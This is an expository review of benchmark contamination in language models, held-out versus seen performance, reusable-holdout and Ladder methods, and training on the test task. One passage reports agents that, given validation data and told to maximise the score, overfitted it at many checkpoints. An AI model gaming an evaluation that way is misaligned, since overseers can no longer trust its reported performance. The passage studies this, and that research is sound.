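# Held-out and seen task performance in large language models, and the contamination of benchmarks by training data

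## Seen and held-out tests, and how the gap between them is defined

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a model does tasks such as arithmetic, coding or answering medical questions, and to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. A score of 80% on a thousand arithmetic problems matters because it suggests that the model would solve about 80% of similar problems it has not seen. This inference holds only if the thousand problems were also new to the model.

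Developers train language models on text from across the internet, and most benchmarks are on the internet too, so the training data often includes test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists this overlap, known as data contamination, among the reasons test scores give limited insight into real-world performance. It is hard to establish how much contamination distorts a given score, partly because "the model has seen the test" can mean several things.

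### The stages of training

Developers first collect and filter a large body of text. In pretraining, they feed this text to the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining teaches the model many facts and patterns, but at this stage the model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, then trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. A computer can check success in mathematics and programming, so developers look for large collections of problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks are collections of this kind.

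Test items can enter a model's training data at any stage of training. Few developers publish that data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how its models were trained. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then by 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents. The later stages were fine-tuning on worked answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The team included instruction data in midtraining to prepare for these later stages, so even the "base" model has had some practice at answering questions.

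### Why a test should be held out

The standard safeguard is to keep the test apart from the training material. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each solvable in two to eight elementary steps. They set 1,000 problems aside as the test and trained on the remaining 7,500. They also avoided problems that share a template or differ only on the surface, reasoning that a held-out score means more when each problem is relatively unique. If the test problems had been training problems with new names, a model could have scored well by recognising the template.

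*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by having the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell them apart by their scores, and someone testing a language model usually cannot inspect its training data.

Exposure is the presence of an item, or a version of it, in a model's training data. Contamination is exposure of items from a benchmark that someone later uses to evaluate the model. Decontamination means removing those items and their near-copies from the training data, or correcting the score to account for them.

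### Five degrees of "seen"

GSM8K's test set includes this question, slightly shortened here: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She sells nine eggs, so the answer is $18. A model could have "seen" this question in any of five ways.

| What the training data contain | Example | What could carry over to the test |
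|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The duck question, word for word | The answer, 18 |
| A paraphrase or translation | "Of the 16 eggs Janet collects daily, three go on her plate and four into muffins…", or "Janets Enten legen täglich 16 Eier…" | The steps and the answer |
| Another item from the same benchmark | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many in all? (72) | The benchmark's style, length and usual steps |
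| The same kind of task | A worksheet problem from elsewhere: a farmer picks 40 apples, keeps 12 and sells the rest at 50 cents each | The method for word problems |
| Only the general subject | A page that explains subtraction and multiplication | Background knowledge |

A paraphrased test item differs very little from the original. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reworded the duck question without changing its numbers or steps, and a filter that looks for ten matching words in a row no longer caught it. Soft contamination is exposure to items that match the test in meaning but not in wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a broad definition of such items, in which a training text duplicates a test item if learning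 to solve one is enough to solve the other.

Every count of contaminated items depends on how broadly contamination is defined. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem about Diane's age and a test problem about Emil's that differ only in names and numbers. The answers are 47 and 50, so a memorised answer would be wrong, but the steps are the same. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination, but it would be under the test that Spiesberger and colleagues apply.

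*DCR* (2025), a framework for quantifying contamination, separates exposure to a test question alone from exposure to the question with its answer. A model can learn to recognise the question in either case, but it can memorise the answer only if the answer was also in the training data.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, formally define the types of contamination in the top three rows of the table. Contamination is exact if the leaked data are a subset of the test set, semantic if they include an item with the same meaning for each test item, and domain-level if they come from the same distribution as the test, as two random halves of one benchmark do. They fine-tuned a version of the open model Mistral 7B on general instructions mixed with leaked items, each included three times. They also fine-tuned a clean counterpart on the same number of examples, with no leaked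 items. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the clean model got between 25% and 29% right, while the contaminated model got 98% under exact contamination, 97% under semantic and 86% under domain-level. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the gains were 44, 44 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The domain-level gain was presumably smaller on MMLU because TruthfulQA's items share a pattern, while training on a law question helps little with a chemistry question.

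Researchers disagree about whether training on sister items counts as contamination. Chai and colleagues say it does, but Cobbe and colleagues published 7,500 sister items for models to train on. How to interpret a score depends on which convention the reader uses. A score of 86% on TruthfulQA is a fair result for a model trained for that test, but misleading for one advertised as truthful.

Further down the table, "seen" applies to tasks more than to items. A task is seen if a given stage of training included that kind of task, and held out if it did not. Training on material that resembles a benchmark's task but doesn't contain its items is called training on the test task. Nobody objects to the kind of training in the bottom row, since a model trained without any subtraction could not solve the problem about Janet's eggs.

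### How tests get into training data

The most obvious way for benchmarks to enter training data is web scraping. GSM8K is publicly available on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents dataset builders collect in bulk. In a 16-gigabyte sample from the GitHub part of RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset, Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 14 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

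Individual benchmark problems also spread when people discuss them. Forum threads, solution write-ups and research papers often quote a problem together with its answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, prints the problem about Natalia's clips with its full solution. Yang and colleagues' paper warning about rephrased test items contains both the problem about Janet's ducks and a paraphrase of it.

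Instruction-tuning sets add more overlap with benchmarks, because their compilers build them partly from existing question collections. Yang and colleagues found that MathInstruct contained rephrasings of 15.4% of the test problems in MATH, a competition-mathematics benchmark. In FLAN, another instruction-tuning set, they found a question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich that also appears in MMLU. Some of these matches may be coincidental, since a narrow topic like this allows few distinct questions.

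Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, can reproduce test items without anyone intending it. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contains reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, including the task of adding the numbers from 1 to *n*. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that some developers now have models reword existing material deliberately and at scale. If that material includes a benchmark item, multiple paraphrases of the item also enter the training data.

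Some deliberate use is ordinary practice, such as fine-tuning on a published training split or choosing data to strengthen the skills that benchmarks measure. Training on the test questions to climb a ranking is cheating, but to outsiders it may look just like an accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared verbatim in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team, which reports scores on ZebraLogic, has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

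A secret test blocks these routes and, according to Angulo and colleagues, no others. If a private medical benchmark is written from published case reports, a model that has trained on the reports can still use what it learned from them. A forecasting question becomes a recall question if the event happened before the training cutoff, the date after which no material entered the training data. A new item can follow an old template. A model with web access may look up the answer during the test, which involves no training.

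### Three questions about a contaminated score

Finding a test item, such as the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, in a model's training set establishes that the model saw the item, but not how much the exposure changed the model's score or whether its ability extends to new items.

Researchers check whether a test item was in the training data by searching the training set or, where they have no access to it, by membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs or probabilities whether it was trained on a text. Singh (2026) stresses in *LeakScale* that an item's presence in the training data is only loosely tied to the model's score. An item can appear in training without changing the model's behaviour, while a small piece of benchmark-specific information can change the model's answers without leaving an obvious textual match.

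The causal effect of exposure on a model's score is its score after training with the exposed items minus its score after training without them, all else equal. For a whole benchmark, this difference is called the inflation. Simply deleting the exposed items would also give the clean model less training, so Chai and colleagues gave theirs an equal number of examples. For a released model, the second score does not exist, because developers do not train a leading model twice to measure the difference. Singh obtains both scores experimentally by training two add-ons to one model, each exposed to the half of the items that the other lacks.

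New test items, like seen ones, vary in how close they are to the training data, so a gain may extend to some new items and not others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half and to 87% on the untrained half, but stayed at about 28% on a related set of detective puzzles. They use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related tasks. They concede that the detective puzzles are a weak check, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them from the start. The gain extended much less on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, where the same training raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on the trained half and only to 49% on the untrained half.

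Shallow generalisation may not matter if developers bring every common task into the training data, because users will then seldom meet a task outside it and the model will still be useful. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this argument, but reply that developers should then say openly that they have stopped keeping training and test separate. They add that even perfect performance on familiar tasks may not mean that a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

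### The arithmetic of inflation

Take a benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult items and a model that would get 60% of them right with no exposure. Let a fifth of the items be in its training data, and let the model get 90% of those right. It then solves 480 of the 800 unexposed items and 180 of the 200 exposed ones, 660 in all. The score reads 66%, and the inflation is 6 points. In general, if exposure affects a share *p* of the items and lifts accuracy on them from *a* to *b*, then

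inflation = *p* × (*b* − *a*),

which here is 0.2 × 30 points. The 30 points are the seen-unseen gap, the score on seen items minus the score on comparable unseen ones. Gap and inflation are different quantities, and a large gap on a few items may hardly move the headline score.

The formula assumes that exposure to some items does not affect scores on the others. On the MuSR benchmark, scores on the two halves differed by less than one point after training, although both had risen by more than 20 points. An auditor who looked only for a gap would have concluded that the model was uncontaminated.

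The word "comparable" is even more problematic. Singh notes that exposed and unexposed items may differ in difficulty, format, popularity or the amount of related training material. Spiesberger and colleagues found such a difference in CodeForces, a collection of programming-contest problems, where easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. In each of the invented cases below, the clean score is 60% and a fifth of the items are exposed.

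| Exposed items compared with the rest | Accuracy on unexposed items | Accuracy on exposed items without exposure | Accuracy on exposed items with exposure | Reported score | Difference, exposed minus unexposed | True inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 60% | 60% | 90% | 66% | 30 points | 6 points |
| Easier | 55% | 80% | 90% | 62% | 35 points | 2 points |
| Harder | 65% | 40% | 65% | 65% | 0 points | 5 points |

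When the exposed items are easier, multiplying the observed difference by the exposed share gives 7 points of inflation. The true figure is 2, because most of the 35-point difference existed before exposure. When the exposed items are harder, the same calculation gives zero, although the true inflation is 5 points. Correcting these estimates requires the model's accuracy on the exposed items without exposure, which testing the contaminated model alone cannot provide.

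## Statistical theory of reused test sets

A benchmark score can be too high even if no test item is in the training data. Developers who reuse a test for years keep the models that score well on it, and some of those models score well by luck. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Theory from around 2015 implied that it could be severe, but replications on image benchmarks and in competitions found little of it. Those replications are a main reason to trust benchmarks, so it matters whether their findings apply to language models.

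### What a fresh test guarantees

Suppose an examiner draws *n* items at random from a large pool, and nothing about the model depends on which items came up. The score then differs from the model's accuracy on the whole pool only through the luck of the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits that luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply it to *k* models at once: the probability that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most

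2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*).

For *k* models tested on *n* items, allowing a 5% chance that any score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than the margin ε gives ε = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)). With 1,000 items and one model, the margin is about 4.3 points, so a score of 80% puts the true accuracy between roughly 76% and 84%. With 10,000 models, all fixed before anyone sees a score, the margin is about 8.0 points and holds for all of them at once. The margin less than doubles because it depends on the number of models only through the logarithm.

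### When scores guide the next model

The condition behind the formula no longer holds once a developer uses a model's test score to decide what to try next. The next model then depends on the test items, even if the developer has never read them.

Blum and Hardt devised an attack that uses reported scores to inflate a test result. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the attacker knows nothing about the subject. The attacker submits 400 sheets of random answers, which all score close to 50%, and discards those that score below 50%. The remaining 200 or so average about 51.3%, so on a typical question slightly more than half of them have the right answer. The attacker then submits a final sheet that answers each question by majority vote among them. It scores about 64%, although the attacker would still get only half of any new questions right. This error of about 14 points is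 twice the 7-point margin for 401 models fixed in advance, even though only the final submission used earlier scores.

In general, the error an attacker can produce this way grows with √(*k*/*n*), where for fixed models it grows only with √(log *k*/*n*).

An analyst can overfit a held-out set without intending to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 strongest and built a classifier from their votes, which is a common method. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. Its true accuracy was 50%, and its score on a fresh test set of the same size would have been within 1.4 points of that.

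### Two ways to ration feedback

Both classical remedies let developers keep using the test but restrict what they learn from it. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, an algorithm named Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out set and works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the simulations, blurred with random noise), the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The developer knew that number already and learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
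3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Because of the noise, replacing any single held-out item would barely change the probability of each answer, a property known as differential privacy. This keeps a developer from detecting individual items and tailoring a model to them. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them count against the budget. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

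The proven guarantee requires about 17 million held-out items, by the paper's formula, to answer 1,000 queries to within 10 points with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulations and did not intend the values in the proof to be used directly.

The Ladder is a simpler method, in which the organiser of a leaderboard keeps the best score so far and announces a new one only if it beats the old by a set step. If the best score is 70% and the step is one point, a submission that scores 70.6% and one that scores 52% both get the reply "70%". A submission that scores 71.4% gets the rounded score "71%", which becomes the new best. The attacker with the random answer sheets no longer learns which sheets were slightly above average, apart from the few that set a record.

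The proof works by counting the histories of replies a developer could receive. With one-point steps, the best score can rise at most about a hundred times, which limits the number of these histories. Each history leads to one next model, so Hoeffding's inequality can cover every model that could arise. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give figures for a variant that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. On 5,000 test items, that raises the margin from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

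The original Ladder's error is at most of order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3) however the developer chooses submissions, but most submissions get no score of their own. Some limitation of this kind seems unavoidable. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) recounts that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately score more than about *n*² models chosen in response to earlier answers. Blum and Hardt also reran a real photo-quality competition, with 1,785 submissions, under a version of the Ladder, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The rerun is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

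### ImageNet and Kaggle

Few benchmarks ever adopted either remedy. Researchers simply reused their tests, which makes the record of those tests a natural experiment.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two image-recognition test sets that had been heavily used for almost ten years. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny images, they collected 2,000. They then ran a decade's worth of models on both.

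Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and the best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the newer, better models lost less than the older ones. On ImageNet the new score was about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point gain on the old test went with an eleven-point gain on the new. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. This suggests that a decade of tuning had not merely fitted models to the old images, since later gains should then have shrunk on the new ones.

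Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test, a difference between the two pools of images, and chance. Chance accounts for about one point. The difference between pools can be large even when the images are collected by nearly identical procedures. Models scored two points higher than on the original test when the new photographs were ones that 93% of crowd workers, on average, had matched to the category. When that average was 73%, close to the original's 71%, they scored 12 points lower. Slightly harder images are therefore the most likely cause of the drop, though Recht and colleagues concede that their design cannot exclude an overfitting penalty that is the same for every model.

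The machine-learning competition platform Kaggle avoids this difficulty. It normally divides each test at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. Any systematic difference between the two scores should come from overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions, 34 of them scored by accuracy. In all but five of the 34, the average difference was within about two points and as likely to be negative as positive. One of the five did not split its test at random, and the others had very small tests, such as 90 items or recordings from only seven people. The top tenth of submissions showed signs of real overfitting, but of about one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that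 many people will reuse.

In the ImageNet study, rankings held but scores did not. The Kaggle study found that scores held, but Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out rankings because noise alone can reorder contestants with nearly equal scores. For example, twenty contestants within half a point of each other on a test of a few thousand items may finish in almost any order.

Moritz Hardt, who helped devise the Ladder, has since written *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), a book on why benchmarks worked. In an essay of the same title, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, since accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images made as different from ImageNet as they could manage. They retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and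 the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This supports using benchmark rankings to choose between designs, but it is of little help in predicting how often a model will be wrong.

### Why overfitting was so mild

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers unknowingly follow the Ladder algorithm. If researchers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best score and ignore small fluctuations, they extract little information from the test set.

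Another explanation is that the models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that image classifiers tend to give the same answers to the same images. Testing a thousand nearly identical models gives far fewer chances of a lucky score than testing a thousand independent ones. Accuracy can still improve, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

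Bertran and colleagues tested a third idea, that successful methods are short to describe. They had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus, improve models on eight datasets with feedback from a validation set, a held-out set for choosing between models. Another instance condensed the winning method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A prompt that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test items. The formal bound is weak, though, because it permits an error of about 20 points for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 items. More persuasive evidence comes from a test in which the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result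 was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, and those advantages disappeared in the rebuilt models. Agents given ordinary instructions did not overfit badly.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

In all of this work, information about the test reaches the model only through scores. ImageNet models, for example, learned from a fixed training set of about 1.3 million images, separate from the test. A score rounded to a whole percentage point conveys less than seven bits, whereas a web page in the training data can reveal a whole test question and its answer. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder prevents this kind of leak. A private test can keep the items out of the training data, but developers can still overfit to its scores.

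Unknown training data also undermine model rankings, which had held up on ImageNet. In his essay, Hardt points out that a worse model can rank higher because it was trained more on the test task, and he proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt from October, sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

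The tests are often small, too. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives a margin of 10.6 points for a single model before any reuse. Developers also use benchmark items to choose prompts, which biases the winning configuration's score, according to *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). If 100 prompts all had a true accuracy of 60% and their sampling errors on 1,000 items were independent, the best would score almost 64%. Kaggle contestants have a reason to resist such gains because the private score decides the prize, but a company that advertises a public score has no such reason.

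Language models are rarely compared on a single score. The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record, but on a benchmark with ten tasks, a model can be the best under one weighting of the tasks and mediocre under another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the necessary test size then grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With only about log *k* criteria, it rises from order log *k* to order √*k*. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt. On HELM Lite, when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in about 1% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every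 task, this happened in 99% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

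## Experiments on trained and untrained tasks across model sizes

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark without having seen any of its items if its training included the same kind of task. Researchers measure this advantage by training a model on some tasks, withholding others and testing it on both. They repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), to see whether larger models do better on the withheld tasks.

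### How researchers hold out a task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known early experiment in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and grouped them into twelve clusters by type of task, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the datasets and named the result FLAN.

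Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning had included nothing from its cluster, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. Withholding a single dataset would have made the test too easy, because training on five inference datasets also prepares a model for the sixth.

Similar tasks can still end up on both sides of the split. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, as in a paraphrase dataset, is close to judging whether one follows from the other, so the team removed the paraphrase cluster from training whenever they tested inference, and vice versa. Some reading-comprehension datasets also require common sense, so the team dropped both the reading-comprehension and commonsense clusters before testing those datasets. Deciding which tasks are too similar is a judgement call. In one experiment the team trained on reading comprehension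 and held out closed-book question answering, although both give practice in answering questions.

In these experiments, "held out" means only that a task was excluded from fine-tuning, so it may still have occurred in pretraining. For example, about 10% of FLAN's pretraining data was not in English, so the model had been trained on text in other languages before it was tested on translation.

### Seen and held-out scores in larger models

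On tasks from held-out clusters, the 137-billion-parameter FLAN clearly outperformed the same model without instruction tuning. Without worked examples, it also beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Wei and colleagues then held out three clusters (inference, closed-book questions and common sense) and tuned models of five sizes on most of the others. After tuning, the two largest models (68 and 137 billion parameters) did better on the held-out tasks than before, while the three smallest (422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion) did worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for the general skill of following instructions.

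The general skill of following instructions seems to be much of what carries over to held-out tasks. Fine-tuning on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, led to far lower held-out scores. Instruction tuning also helped little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such datasets.

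The 8-billion threshold did not apply in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), where models well below that size also improved on held-out tasks. The team fine-tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. Every subset included the same eight seen tasks, which the team scored on items kept out of training. The main held-out test was MMLU. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised held-out scores by about the same amount, and scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks for every model size except the smallest. The two experiments differ in model design, number of tasks and prompt style, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

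Scores on the seen tasks, by contrast, peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. Past that peak, the gap between seen and held-out tasks narrowed both because held-out scores rose and because seen-task scores fell. A narrower gap is therefore an improvement only if it comes from higher held-out scores.

A model's score on seen tasks also does not show how much of its training will carry over to held-out tasks. Part of the Flan Collection consists of reversed tasks, such as writing a film review to match a given sentiment instead of judging the sentiment of a review. When Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without these, its score on the seen tasks stayed at 73.8%, but its MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%.

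MMLU was not perfectly held out either. Its multiple-choice format resembles that of many training tasks, and Yang and colleagues found one of its questions in FLAN data.

### Unfamiliar wording of familiar requests

A model can be familiar with a task but not with the wording of an instruction for it. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. They compared models' scores under these instructions with their scores under wordings from the models' fine-tuning data.

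| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 points |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 points |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 points |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 points |

Sun and colleagues saw no sign that the loss from new wording shrinks with scale across the Flan-T5 models, which range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. (Their introduction gives the largest Flan-T5's loss as 6.9 points, but their results table gives the 2.2 shown here.) The loss depended on how much the wording differed from the training instructions. On MMLU, where the students' instructions happened to resemble the training ones, Flan-T5 lost only about half a point. The Alpaca models lost 14 to 16 points when sorting texts into several categories.

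In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. It had apparently learned to respond to certain phrasings as much as to the task requested. All of these models are small, and Sun and colleagues thought that much larger ones might handle unfamiliar instructions better. Still, the experiment shows that overall scores can rise with model size while the drop caused by unfamiliar instructions stays the same.

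### Experiments with invented tasks

Nobody can list every task in a pretraining corpus, so a held-out task in a language-model experiment may not be new to the model. Smaller experiments avoid this problem by generating all the tasks from scratch.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made a very large number of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images in a different way for each task and shuffling the labels. The model was given a series of labelled examples from one task and had to label the next image. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones. With enough tasks and a large enough model, training instead produced a general procedure for working out the labels from the examples, which also worked on tasks not seen in training.

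Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, studied the switch in a setting simple enough to compute the ideal answers. Each task was a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict outputs from a few noisy examples. One strategy is to work out which training rule best fits the examples, which is the best possible approach on the training rules but fails on any other. Another is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for every possible rule. Models trained on few rules behaved like the first strategy. Once the number of rules passed a threshold, somewhere above 16,000 in the main experiment, they behaved like ridge regression and could handle new rules.

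In both experiments, the gap between seen and unseen tasks closed because the model changed its method, and the variety of the training tasks was the deciding factor. But the unseen tasks came from the same generator as the seen ones, so they were like newly written GSM8K problems, which are new examples of a familiar kind of problem.

Real training data also contain some tasks far more often than others. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which tasks a small model fails to learn. In their simplified setup, solving a task requires several features, some more important than others. A feature's usefulness is its task's share of the training data multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A model with room for *N* features learns the *N* most useful ones.

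Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features have importance 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has importance 0.05. A model with room for four features uses them all for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A larger model learns the rare task's best feature as its fifth.

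During training, the small model learns a little from each rare example, but the common examples overwrite it before the next rare one arrives. Larger models retain more in between. To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, one about the hidden order of 100 random tokens and one a form of modular arithmetic. The frequency of task examples ranged from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. They trained on half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task and tested on the other half. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and could also solve the untrained examples, so they had not merely memorised the training examples. Models learned less well when the same number of examples came in bunches with long gaps between them.

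Two artificial tasks are a narrow basis for the account by Huang and colleagues, who present it as complementary to others. If the account is right, a rare task can appear in the training data of both a large and a small model but be a seen task, in any useful sense, only for the large one. They also point out that making a task more frequent in the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model bigger.

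### Giving every model the same practice

Some developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, some rewrite web text to look more like exam questions, and some choose their mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a particularly direct method, which scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to the whole corpus. Even the top-ranked documents have a similarity of only about 0.5, where identical texts would score 1, so a filter that looks for copied test questions would presumably find little to remove.

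This is training on the test task, a term that comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They wanted to know how much of the apparent progress between generations of models it explains. They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this formula to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

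accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the amount of pretraining compute, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

To give every model the same practice before the test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The difference between the generations shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was not statistically significant.

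They also produced the effect artificially by fine-tuning only the older models on the practice data. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without this fine-tuning, a lead much like that of the real newer models. Another round of fine-tuning on the practice data, this time for all the models, removed the lead.

Leaked test questions could in principle also explain the newer models' lead, and changing the question format helps to separate the two explanations. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use a cloze format, in which the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU usually lists all the options in the prompt, and the model must pick a letter.

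| Benchmark | Format | Difference between newer and older models | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Cloze | Not significant | |
| ARC | Pick a letter | 12 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | Cloze | Not significant | |
| HellaSwag | Pick a letter | 11 points | 0.9 points |
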